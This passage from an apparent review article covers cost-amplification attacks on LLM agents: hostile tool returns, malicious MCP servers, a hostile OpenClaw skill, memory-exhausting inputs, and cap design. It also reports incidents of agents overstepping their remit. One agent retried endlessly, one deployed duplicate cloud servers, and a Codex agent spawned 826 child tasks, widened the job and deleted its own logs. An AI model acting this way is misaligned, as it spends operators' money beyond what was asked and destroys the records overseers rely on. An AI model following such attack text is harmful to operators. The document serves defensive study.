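Sonnet 5 has the largest factor in the table, but it was the most resistant model on most of the business tasks. On the chat-channel task, it made 26 calls instead of 5 and stopped before reaching the limit. Its geometric mean increase over the first five rows was about 4-fold, compared with 19-fold for Qwen.

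Requests rose 93.9-fold, from 29 to about 2,723. The agent could take at most 60 steps in AppWorld, so it must have averaged at least 45 requests per step. Those requests loaded the apps, but they didn't each require a model call, so the model bill almost certainly rose by much less than 94 times.

Yu and colleagues selected the tasks. For the STATE-Bench, Enterprise-Worlds and WorkBench rows and Qwen's AppWorld result, they compared the most expensive attacked run with a typical normal run. Attacks not tailored to the model were much weaker. When they reused existing tools on STATE-Bench with four models, the number of calls rose 1.6- to 3.6-fold, and only two of five runs with Sonnet 5 and three of six with DeepSeek passed the task checks.

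In a separate comparison using Qwen and Sonnet, total tokens rose by a median of 8.7 times. The estimated increase was only 1.6 times when repeated text was counted roughly once. Neither figure measures cost directly, but if caching worked throughout, the increase in cost would probably be closer to 1.6 times.

### From simulated tools to deployed agents

The studies differ in how much the attacker controls. In Xu and colleagues' study, the attacker writes a text in advance, and the average number of steps rises less than fourfold. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the attacker controls a server that can respond to each call, much like McIlroy's adversary for quicksort, and the number of output tokens rises by a factor of 66 or more. The comparison is rough because the studies use different measures, models and tasks. Still, results for an attacker who runs a tool server shouldn't be assumed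 to hold for one who can only edit a web page.

Attackers may be able to get malicious tools installed. Lee and colleagues note that malicious MCP packages have already appeared on npm, a public software library, but they cite no case of one being used to raise costs. The automated screening that Zhou and Yu and their colleagues tested also mostly failed to detect their attacks.

The cost of such a tool to an operator depends on how often agents use it. None of these experiments estimates that frequency, and an experiment can't do so if its tasks are chosen so that the agent will meet the malicious text. Suppose a tool multiplies the cost of an otherwise average run by 142. If 1 in 100 runs uses it, the operator's total bill rises to 2.4 times its normal level. If 1 in 10,000 does, the bill rises by 1.4%.

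Simulated tools also remove conditions that could shorten or lengthen a run. Xu and colleagues used them to avoid unreachable pages, login barriers and rate limits. In a deployed agent, a rate limit might cut off a loop, but an error might make the agent try again. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on defences, uses false timeout errors to cause repeated calls. Genuine errors could presumably have a similar effect without an attacker.

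Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen-Code are the best evidence here that large increases can occur outside purpose-built research agents. But the results come from seven problems with a limit of 1,000 turns, and many operators may set lower limits, compress the history or have a person watching. These experiments also counted steps, calls or tokens, not the amount billed.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) provides some evidence that agents can fail to stop outside a simulator. It describes agents with real access to email, files and the chat service Discord. They fell into conversations that kept consuming resources, and in response to harmless requests they started background processes with no condition for ending them. A long run in a deployed system therefore isn't by itself evidence of an attack.

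## Measurements on paid APIs and complete agent products

Two other groups estimated the dollar cost of their attacks by multiplying token counts by list prices, so their figures are not amounts that a provider charged. One group sent hostile tool returns to models through the paid APIs that operators use, and the other installed a hostile skill in a complete agent product.

### An approved tool with hostile returns

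In Zhang and colleagues' *Persistent Billable State*, the attacker controls what an approved tool returns. The user makes a harmless request, and the model decides whether to call the tool.

The main experiment had 243 runs, some of them harmless, on 11 model versions from six families. The runs averaged about six turns and covered six attacks. The most direct attack returned extra text on every call and encouraged the agent to call the tool again. Others started with short returns and lengthened them later, or asked the model for long answers. One attack used several tools and changed their descriptions, which an attacker who controls only the returns couldn't do.

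The researchers calculated a factor for each run by dividing its total input tokens by the input tokens of its first call. The highest factor was 14,293. The table gives the median factor for harmless runs and for the direct attack, and the highest factor from any of the four attacks tried on every family.

| Model family | Harmless runs, median | Direct attack, median | Attack median divided by harmless median | Highest factor under attack |
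|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 4,337 | 183 | 14,293 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 | 162 | 11,116 |
| Nemotron | 55.1 | 3,600 | 65 | 5,750 |
| Llama 3.3 | 42.3 | 40 | 0.9 | 2,437 |
| Qwen3 | 1.0 | 834 | 834 | 1,461 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 107 | 3.0 | 402 |

Harmless runs had factors of up to 209, since their history grows too. Dividing the attack median by the harmless median removes some of this effect and gives ratios from 0.9 to 834. The 834 is misleading because Qwen3's harmless runs had a factor of exactly 1, which means they ended after one model call, before reading a tool return. The harmless runs also used a different task from the attacked ones, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

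The first inputs must have been very short for the factors to get this high. A run that started with 3,000 tokens, like the museum run, would have to process about 43 million input tokens to reach a factor of 14,293. That would cost $343 at Claude Fable 5.2's price without caching. Among the runs whose price Zhang and colleagues could calculate, the most expensive cost $3.404.

The researchers could calculate a price for 69 attack runs, about a third of the total, and for nine harmless ones. The most expensive harmless run cost $0.025, while 51 of the 69 attack runs cost more than $0.10. That threshold was the medium setting of the researchers' own spending cap, not a real operator's budget. Runs cost an average of $0.82 under attack and $0.014 without one, a ratio of about 59. This is still a large increase for an operator, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the headline factor. The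 ratio doesn't account for caching discounts, and the records of these runs don't include the caching settings.

Across all the models and attacks, runs with more turns had higher factors (a rank correlation of 0.79). On Llama 3.3, all nine direct attacks ended within two turns and had an average factor of 23, while the attack that started with short returns averaged 386. When Zhang and colleagues cut 44 recorded attacks off after two, three or four turns, the gap between the more and less affected model families shrank from about 4-fold to 1.5-fold. Much of the apparent difference in vulnerability between models may therefore come from when they stop.

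Results also varied a lot between repeated runs of the same attack. In one set of 11 runs on Llama 3.3, more than half ended after a single model call, but one reached the factor of 2,437 in the table. An operator could therefore test such an attack several times without seeing any effect and still be vulnerable to it.

### Holding the task and the number of turns fixed

The small document-search test described earlier, in which 400 extra tokens on one return recurred in every later call, had eight sessions, two in each of four conditions: normal returns, extra text on the first return, extra text on every return, and extra text on every return with the host program removing the extra text before the next model call. The agent found the right document in all eight sessions.

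When every return included extra text, the fourth call was 25% longer than in a normal session. When the host program removed that text, the fourth call was within eight tokens of its normal length. The added length therefore recurred because the host program kept the text, and it didn't require any unusual behavior from the model.

Zhang and colleagues excluded the token counts of two sessions because of unexplained jumps, which left one normal session as the baseline for all the others. This probably doesn't matter much, because the mechanism is simple. The token increases were small. Adding 400 tokens to the first return caused 1,215 extra input tokens over the session, which would cost about one cent on Claude Fable 5.2.

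Another test compared attacked and harmless sessions, each with four turns and four tool calls. The researchers ran five sessions of each kind with two providers, Groq and Mistral, and accounted for caching discounts. Every session completed its task.

| Attack | Cost compared with harmless session, Groq | Cost compared with harmless session, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.25 times | 1.31 times |
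| Returns that grow on a fixed schedule | 1.19 times | 1.24 times |
| Short returns that grow later | 0.88 times | 1.00 times |

The last attack didn't increase the cost, probably because its returns had only four turns to grow. Resending the history cost more than any of the attacks did. Before caching discounts, the harmless sessions cost 1.56 times (Groq) and 1.66 times (Mistral) as much as the same calls would have without history.

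The test measured the effect of longer returns alone in a short run, and that effect was modest. Because the test fixed the number of turns, and extra turns are the most effective way to raise an agent's cost, the results don't show that 31% is the most an attacker can add.

The comparison of ways to handle old tool returns, described earlier, also used short sessions of three tool steps each. Keeping all the old returns increased input tokens by 33% to 46% and cost by 21% to 36%. The median difference was about a hundredth of a cent per session, so a million such sessions would cost roughly $100 more. The percentages would presumably be higher in longer sessions, since more history accumulates.

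Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral, Groq and the maintainers of three software toolkits for building agents. The maintainers of the MCP toolkit for Python closed the report, saying that their software doesn't send tool results back to the model and that the host program should limit what goes back. The other recipients were still reviewing their reports when the paper appeared.

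### A hostile skill in OpenClaw

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) tested a hostile skill in a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw's public registry offers more than 5,700 skills from outside developers, each of which a user can install with a single command.

Before fetching news headlines, the skill made the agent complete a verification procedure with several steps, each requiring a long piece of text. The agent then received the headlines as usual. Zhou and colleagues' malicious tool server worked in much the same way. The table gives the input tokens for a normal request and for three versions of the attack.

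| Model | Normal request | Mild attack | Medium attack | Strong attack | Cost, normal | Cost, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 (4.3 times) | 91,556 (6.9 times) | 218,697 (16.4 times) | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 (2.8 times) | 147,991 (2.7 times) | 154,844 (2.9 times) | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 (4.2 times) | 229,354 (3.8 times) | 310,394 (5.1 times) | $0.187 | $1.011 |

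The agent returned the right result in every case except the strong attack on Claude, which produced no usable answer. That run used the most tokens and cost about a dollar. It filled the context window, so the host program had to compress the history. Dong and colleagues estimated the run's total token use by adding the maximum size of the window to the tokens used after compression, so this figure is less certain than the others.

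Gemini has by far the highest factor because its normal request used many fewer tokens. The attack added more tokens on Claude (about 250,000, compared with 205,000 on Gemini). If Gemini's normal request had used as many tokens as DeepSeek's, the strong attack on Gemini would have had a factor of 4.0 instead of 16.4.

The agents also avoided part of the attack by using OpenClaw's ability to run code. They wrote short scripts to generate the required text instead of producing it token by token. No attacked run used more than 5,333 output tokens, whereas attacked agents in Zhou and colleagues' simulator averaged at least 57,255. The models and the amount of required text also differed, so scripting may not explain the whole gap, but it is a good reason to doubt that output factors from a simulator apply to agents with general-purpose tools.

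Scripting didn't eliminate the extra cost, because the model uses turns to write and run a script, and it reprocesses the conversation history on each turn. An attack designed to increase expensive output tokens therefore mostly increased input tokens. On DeepSeek, which began scripting early, the strong attack used only slightly more tokens than the mild one.

The normal request is also only an approximate baseline. Dong and colleagues describe it as a comparable request to the same agent, not the same sequence of steps without the attack. When they compared one strong attack on Gemini with a matched normal run, the factor was 8.9, and the attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds. Variation between runs may explain part of the difference from 16.4.

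The dollar figures are upper bounds because they include cached input at full price. On Claude, 95% of the input under the strong attack came from the cache, compared with 85% normally. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, Claude's input bill rises 3.1-fold instead of 5.1-fold. For DeepSeek, the increase falls from 2.9-fold to about 2.3-fold.

For Gemini, this adjustment changes nothing, because 9.4% of the input was uncached both with and without the attack. DeepSeek's normal request also had 9.4% uncached input. Dong and colleagues say they used the providers' own data when it was available, so some of these splits between cached and uncached input may be estimates.

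An earlier version of the paper tested only Gemini and reported 6 to 7 times the normal number of tokens, and about 9 times in a costly failure. The current version's abstract still gives those figures, and Zhang and colleagues cite them, so comparisons of published factors need to account for which version each figure comes from.

Whether a user would notice the repeated tool calls depends on how they use the assistant. A chat window may display every call, while a terminal that shows only progress updates can reduce them to a few short messages. A scheduled task may display nothing, although the calls still appear in logs and usage records. A skill that runs every hour could therefore add a small cost many times before anyone checks those records. Dong and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test scheduled runs in their main experiments.

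The paper also points out that OpenClaw puts the instructions of every enabled skill into every model call, much as some host programs do with tool descriptions, but it doesn't measure the cost.

### Flaws that exhaust memory and disk space

The memory and disk flaws that Luo and colleagues found let an attacker stop an agent from working without raising its model bill. Their program, AgentDoS, uses directed fuzzing, which generates inputs aimed at particular parts of the code. It finds where the agent stores data, then has a language model write ordinary-sounding requests that should reach those parts of the code. It refines the requests based on how much memory or disk space they use.

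The 36 flaws affected 16 of the 20 agents tested. Fifteen of the flaws, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope or SuperAGI, have received CVE identifiers, the standard labels for publicly catalogued software flaws. The tests took about six hours of processor time per agent.

Luo and colleagues gave each agent the minimum hardware its documentation specified, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if it specified none. Some of their test files were about 30 GB, so one file could exceed the disk's capacity. An agent on a larger server would withstand some of these requests, but if it never deleted its downloads, it would still fail eventually.

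The researchers checked all 36 of AgentDoS's reports by hand and found that every one was a real flaw. They also say that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the flaws in their benchmark, but that figure is probably much too high as an estimate of the share it finds overall. The benchmark consisted of those 36 flaws plus two that AgentDoS had missed, which came from a random sample of 5% of the code locations it hadn't flagged. If the other unflagged locations have flaws at a similar rate, AgentDoS missed about 40 flaws and found only about half. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two cases.

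Some of the causes also raise the model bill. Developers often keep data because they can't predict what the agent will need later. In the five best-known agents, 27% of the code locations that keep data until the end of a session store conversation history, which the model rereads and the operator pays for again. Another 36% store activity logs, which take up memory but are never sent to the model.

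One of the agents kept the whole conversation in memory but, by default, sent none of the earlier messages to the model. This keeps the operator's bill low, but the context window never limits the conversation's length, so an attacker can eventually exhaust the server's memory.

The fixes resemble those for the classical attacks. AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's working folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. Luo and colleagues don't report an amplification factor, because they tested whether the agent stopped responding.

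### Why the factors range from about 1 to over 14,000

The published factors mostly measure different things. To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose an attack turns the earlier 10-call run into the 40-call run. Both runs start with a 2,000-token prompt, receive 1,000-token tool returns and generate 300 output tokens per call. The last column of the table gives the factor for this attack under each study's method.

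*OTora*, also in the table, studies attacks that make agents reason for longer. It reports that shopping, email and operating-system agents used up to 10 times as many reasoning tokens under attack, while their accuracy stayed close to normal.

| Study | Quantity measured | Divided by | Reported factor | Factor for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main runs | All input tokens in a run | Input tokens in the same run's first call | 1–14,293 | 430 |
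| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Output tokens for the same questions with a harmless server | 66–658 | 4.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen-Code | Input and output tokens | The same problems without malicious tools | 5.5–142 | 12.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Tool calls, app requests or seconds | The same quantity for the original request | 1.4–94 | 4.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens | A normal request to the same agent | 2.7–16.4 | 13.2 |
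| *OTora* | Reasoning tokens | Normal reasoning tokens | Up to 10 | 4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, four-turn test | Cost with caching | Cost of a harmless four-turn session | 0.88–1.31 | 4.4 |

The example assumes that reasoning makes up the same share of output in both runs. The same attack has a factor from 4 to 430, depending on the method. By the earlier calculation, the operator's bill rises 4.4-fold with caching or 11.5-fold without it.

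Dividing a run's total input tokens by those of its first call can make a cheaper attack look more severe. If the starting prompt were 200 tokens instead of 2,000, the 40-call run would process 788,000 input tokens instead of 860,000. Its cost without caching would fall from $7.36 to $6.78, but its factor would rise from 430 to 3,940. A very short normal answer inflates Zhou and colleagues' factor of 658 in a similar way.

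The headline figures also differ in whether they describe a typical run or an extreme one. The 14,293 comes from one session, and the median for the same attack on the same model family was 4,337. Lee and colleagues' factor of 142 is an average over seven problems, but one of their runs reached 971.

Limits on a run can also determine the factor. On one set of tasks, Yu and colleagues found that running time increased by factors of 12 to 53. Three of the four models reached the 1,200-second limit, so the same attack could have produced higher factors with a longer limit.

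The same group compared four attacks under identical conditions, using two tasks, two models and a limit of 40 turns. The attacks multiplied the number of tool calls by between 1 and 10. The group's own attack caused the largest increase in three of the four combinations of task and model, and tied with Xu and colleagues' LoopTrap in the other. The group had an interest in that result, and a higher turn limit would probably have widened the range. Still, much of the wide spread between published studies disappears when researchers count the same thing over the same number of turns.

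For an operator, the most useful factor would compare the cost of the same task with and without an attack, include caching, and let the agent take as many turns as its normal limits allow. No row in the table meets all three conditions. The four-turn test has a suitable baseline and includes caching, but doesn't let the attacker add turns. Lee and colleagues used the same problems and let the number of turns vary, but they counted tokens without separating cached input from the rest, so their factor of 142 could correspond to a much smaller increase in the bill.

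Even a well-chosen cost multiplier should be reported with a dollar amount. The strong attack on DeepSeek in OpenClaw almost tripled the cost of a request but added only 1.5 cents, while the one on Claude raised the cost about fivefold and added 82 cents. Over 10,000 such requests, an operator would lose about $150 with DeepSeek and $8,200 with Claude, before any caching discount.

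## How much agent costs vary without an attacker

Suppose a task that usually costs $1 costs $2 today. Whether that is suspicious depends on how often harmless runs double in cost by chance. Operators also need to know this to set a spending cap that rarely interrupts legitimate work. Most of the evidence on normal variation comes from coding agents, which researchers can run repeatedly on the same problem.

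### Repeated runs of the same task

Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of 500 software-repair problems four times. They report that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. But among one model's four runs on a problem, the most expensive cost on average only about twice as much as the cheapest.

The two figures are compatible because the 30 is the largest difference among 16,000 runs, while the 2 is an average. It isn't clear whether the 30-fold difference was between two runs of the same model. A ratio that large can also arise because one run ended unusually early, and an unusually short run doesn't matter to someone setting a cap.

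Two other studies used fewer tasks but repeated each one more often. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five problems, with 15 runs for each combination of task description and reasoning setting. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks, running each task ten times on a tidy version of the code and ten times on a messy one.

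The geometric standard deviation, or "spread", is a better way to compare these studies than the gap between the cheapest and most expensive run, because that gap grows with the number of repeats. If a task has a median cost of $1 and a spread of 1.34, about two thirds of its runs cost between $0.75 and $1.34. This assumes that costs are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The table uses the same assumption to convert between the gap and the spread.

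| Study | Runs compared | Most expensive run divided by cheapest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 | About 2 | About 1.4 (estimated) |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | 10 | About 2.5 | About 1.35 (estimated) |
| Smékal | 15 | About 2.8 (estimated) | 1.34 |

The spreads agree closely even though the models and host programs differed, which suggests that 1.3 to 1.4 is a reasonable first guess for a coding task of this kind. Some tasks vary much more. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks, ten runs on the same code used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens, a range that a spread of 1.34 would almost never produce.

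Smékal also found that the variation in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. If a $1 task typically varies by about 30 cents, a $100 task varies by about $30. An operator should therefore set the margin as a multiple of the normal cost rather than a fixed dollar amount.

### What makes some harmless runs expensive

Bai and colleagues found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text cost more than anything else in every phase of the work, even at the discounted price. How the cost divides depends on the model and its prices. In Smékal's runs, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) attributed about 80% of the cost of 2,848 Claude Code runs to saving and rereading cached text, and about 10% to measured output. An attack that doubled the output would therefore raise the bill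 by about half in Smékal's runs but by only about a tenth in Weinberger and Hozez's, before counting the cost of rereading the extra text.

Expensive runs aren't noticeably more successful. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often, so repetition alone doesn't indicate an attack.

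Many expensive runs still succeed, so an operator who cuts them off would lose some successful results. Smékal limited runs to 60 turns, which stopped 112 of them. When he repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished successfully.

Ordinary choices by users also change the cost. Replacing a detailed task description with a short statement of the user's goal raised costs by 30% on average, and by 13% to 115% depending on the task. Changing Kimi K3's reasoning setting from low to maximum raised the typical cost of a run from $0.12 to $0.56. The state of the code mattered less. Trivedi and Schmitt's agents used about 7% fewer input tokens on tidy code. If an operator measures normal costs using detailed requests and low reasoning, a brief request at the maximum setting could easily look like an attack.

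### When shorter tool returns cost more

Shortening tool returns could lower both the normal bill and an attacker's influence on it, but it can also raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI spending at the software company JetBrains, cites a case where removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%. According to the study, this happened because the agent took extra turns to diagnose problems and reread what had been removed.

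The figures come from Weinberger and Hozez, who ran Claude Code on 103 tasks, 712 times with an experimental compression program and 712 times without it, and compared the amounts billed. Costs were higher with the program, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 2.8% to 11.3%. The average number of turns also rose, from 4.46 to 4.69, but they offer this only as a possible explanation. On individual tasks, the amount of text removed was only weakly correlated with the change in cost (0.15, which could be due to chance).

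The compression also could not have saved much, because tool outputs accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost. Removing 38.4% of them would have saved about 1.3% of the total even if the agent had behaved identically. Standing instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about 75%. In terms of the earlier formula, these runs had a large P, a small T and few calls. Compression might save more in long runs with large tool outputs, although an earlier version of the program raised costs by 6.5% in a separate test on long sessions.

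*FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing coding agents' token use, also concludes that extra calls and cache updates can cancel the savings from a shorter history. An operator who starts shortening tool returns should therefore measure the normal bill again instead of assuming it has fallen.

### Predicting the cost of a task in advance

An operator could give each task its own budget if the task's cost were predictable. Bai and colleagues asked each model to inspect the code and estimate how many tokens it would need to solve the problem. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, so the best estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens, so a cap set at the model's own estimate would stop most harmless runs.

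For two of the Claude models, making the estimates cost more than twice as much as doing the task. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task and correlated moderately with the actual values. The models' estimates could help flag tasks that are likely to be expensive, but they are too inaccurate to serve as budgets.

Software developers' estimates of how long each problem would take a person were also only a rough guide to token use. Of the problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

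Smékal used one run of a task, costing about 11 cents, to predict the task's average cost with other descriptions and reasoning settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% when he predicted from other tasks alone. He had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the actual average in 90% of cases, or by 1.7 after ten trial runs. The method suits a task that an agent performs every day, but not one that a user needs done only once.

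### What a cap at twice the median would catch

Suppose an operator knows that a task's costs are log-normal, with a median of $1 and a spread of 1.34. A cap of $2 is 2.37 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.34), so about 0.9% of harmless runs would exceed it. At 10,000 harmless runs a day, the cap would interrupt about 90.

The table compares three caps. The last three columns give the share of runs that would stay below the cap if an attack multiplied every run's cost by 1.5, 2 or 3.

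| Cap | Harmless runs stopped | Missed, cost × 1.5 | Missed, cost × 2 | Missed, cost × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 16% | 0.9% |
| $2.00 | 0.9% | 84% | 50% | 8.3% |
| $3.00 | 0.01% | 99% | 92% | 50% |

The $2 cap would stop most runs whose cost tripled but miss 84% of those whose cost rose by half. An attacker who could keep every run just under $2 would almost double the total bill.

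The result is sensitive to the spread, since the $2 cap would stop 0.3% of harmless runs at a spread of 1.29 and 2% at 1.40. Trivedi and Schmitt's data allow a partial check of the log-normal assumption. They excluded runs more than 50% above or below their group's median, which removed 9.7% of all runs. A log-normal distribution with a spread of 1.34 would put 9.2% outside that range. This match supports the assumption for moderate deviations but is weak evidence about runs above twice the median. A few tasks vary far more than a spread of 1.34 implies, so the true rate of false stops is probably higher than 0.9%.

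Small cost increases are easier to see in averages than in single runs. In Zhang and colleagues' test with four turns per session, the most effective attack raised the cost by 31%, which is less than the ordinary spread between two runs in the coding studies, so no one could reliably recognise it from the cost of one run. With a spread of 1.34, the average of 25 runs of the same task typically varies by only about 6%, so a lasting 31% increase would stand out. A cap on each run and an alarm on the average therefore catch different attacks.

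### From benchmark tasks to everyday use

The calculation assumes that the operator knows what each task normally costs. This is easy to learn on a benchmark, where researchers repeat a fixed set of problems, but harder for a deployed agent, because people give it a mix of small and very large jobs.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% of sessions each cost about $178 or more. If these costs are roughly log-normal, a cap at twice the median would stop about 39% of sessions. A cap that stopped only 1% would have to be about $178, and an attacker could then make a median session about 290 times as expensive before the cap stopped it. An operator with such varied work needs the task-specific budgets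 described earlier.

Benchmarks also leave out users' pauses, which can raise an agent's cost even when they add no text to the conversation. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, examined one day's records of 35,037 sessions with a deployed coding agent. The agent's cache expired after five minutes, and users often took longer than that to read, think or approve a step. In 59% of sessions, the agent had to reprocess text that had expired from the cache. Chang and colleagues estimate that this caused 31.5% of the total cost.

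Real projects also involve many related tasks in the same code, whereas most benchmarks test each task separately. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on sequences of tasks and found that costs specific to a project kept recurring. By learning from earlier tasks, their software reduced the average cost by 18% to 31%.

Other kinds of agent can have very different costs. Among the ten applications that Chang and colleagues tested, Claude Code read up to 99% of its input from the cache, while a research agent that kept rearranging its input read 1% or less. For an agent that ran machine-learning experiments, over 99% of the estimated cost was for the rented computers that ran its code, not for the model, so a token budget would have almost no effect on the bill. The coding studies therefore don't show what cost, or even what spread of costs, is normal for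 an agent that answers customers or searches the web.

Even a baseline from an operator's own records has limits. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared weeks in which engineers submitted similar numbers of code changes. In weeks at the 90th percentile of token use, engineers used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as in weeks at the 10th percentile. Much of the difference came from engineers' consistently different habits, so an engineer's own history is a better baseline than the company average.

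A baseline can also go out of date quickly. During the study, many engineers switched to a newly released model, and in weeks when engineers used that model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of code changes. If the cost of every run rose by 45%, a cap at twice the old median would be only 1.4 times the new one. With a spread of 1.34, the cap would stop about 14% of harmless runs instead of 0.9%.

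## Reported cases of runaway spending

Accounts of real incidents can confirm that agents overspend outside the laboratory. A detailed account shows that an agent can lose a given amount and which limit was missing. These accounts can't show how often such losses happen, because people rarely write about runs that end normally, and a five-figure bill attracts far more attention than a wasted $20.

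The table lists four cases from 2026.

| Case | Trigger | Duration | Reported cost | Missing limit | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | A corrupted record and a failed tool | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Cap on spending or calls | Presumably the company |
| DN42 network scan | Oversized plan and repeated deployment | About a day | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | Cap on cloud spending, or approval for new servers | The operator |
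| Codex child tasks | One request to check a user interface | Unknown | Estimated $78,000 | Cap on spending or child tasks | Reportedly the user |
| Self-refilling wallet | A long coding session | A weekend | $1,000 | Cap on refills | The user's card |

### An accounting agent and a corrupted record

Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) trace the first case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), in which Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, describes what its investigators observed. An unnamed financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases.

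According to Churchill, the agent hit a corrupted null value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem instead of stopping or asking a person. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software services in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions.

These figures imply an average of about $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, $3.30 buys over 400,000 input tokens without caching, and a model can't usually process that much text in a quarter of a second. Either the agent must have run many calls at once, or many of the calls went to paid services other than a language model. In the second case, a token budget might not have counted much of the cost. A cap on calls would have worked in both cases. At the average price, a cap of 100 calls would have limited spending to about $330.

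An alert would have been much less useful. The company was losing at least $830 a minute, so it would have lost about another $4,000 if someone had stopped the agent five minutes after an alert.

Churchill concludes that there was no attacker. The case looks like the Stack Overflow outage, in which an unusual but non-malicious input reached code that handled it very badly. But data triggered the failure, and some companies' accounting systems take in data from outsiders, such as invoices. If a similar agent read such records, an outsider could conceivably cause the same failure on purpose, though nobody has reported this happening.

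### Oversized servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise the technology that connects the internet's main networks. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account by a member of the network who did not operate the agent. On 9 May an agent asked the administrators to register it so it could build an index of the network. It said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its access key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide.

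The operator had given the agent full access to the AWS account. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other cloud services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then applied its deployment template repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole set. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) attributes most of the bill to these repeated deployments, which followed errors. It estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

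The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. After negotiation, AWS reduced the bill by about 71%, to $1,894. The reported costs came from rented servers and related services, so a limit on the agent's tokens would have reduced them only by ending the run earlier.

The DN42 case is also the closest of these to a deliberate attack, because some members tried to waste the agent's resources while it was running. Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, which Amazon charges for, and on trying "LLM tarpits", which are meant to keep a model occupied with endless useless text. Cross also describes attempts to exhaust the agent's context and mislead it, and reports that the agent kept running.

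It isn't clear that any of this raised the bill, and the duplicated servers would have been expensive anyway. The episode is better evidence of motive, a question that Zhang and colleagues' study of hostile tool returns left open. The DN42 members had no obvious financial reason to inflate a stranger's bill. They may have been annoyed that an unwelcome agent was about to scan their network, and they may have been amused, since Lan Tian filed the post under "Fun".

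### One request and 826 child tasks

The largest of the four sums has the weakest evidence. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to check part of a product's user interface on 10 July. The agent started 826 child tasks, switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultra mode, and extended the work to servers, login systems, audits and release preparation. The user had not set a spending limit.

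Cross writes that the incident became public on 26 September and describes the $78,000 as an estimate, but doesn't attribute the account to OpenAI. Cross also reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs, which would make the estimate hard to check. Cross's article on DN42 wrongly identifies Lan Tian as the agent's operator, which is another reason for caution.

One group of 104 child tasks reportedly recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the whole estimated $78,000 went on that group, the average price would be only $0.53 per million tokens, compared with the $2 per million that OpenAI lists for ordinary input on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Either most of the tokens were cheaper cached input, the counters recorded some tokens more than once, or the estimate is wrong.

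Other evidence makes parts of the story plausible. OpenAI found in its own coding tests that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates were low. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* that an agent in Ultra mode couldn't choose a cheaper model for a child it started through Codex's standard tool, so even simple child tasks ran at the full Ultra price. Vaughan also cites a bug report in which the agent started tasks from the command line instead of the standard delegation interface. A limit that counted only tasks started through that interface would miss them.

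If the estimate is right, each child task cost about $94 on average. That is high, but the most expensive 1% of the everyday coding sessions described earlier each cost about $178 or more, so a per-session cap that allowed for them would not have stopped the average child task. A single budget for the whole run, like the one in Docker's tool, could have stopped the work much sooner.

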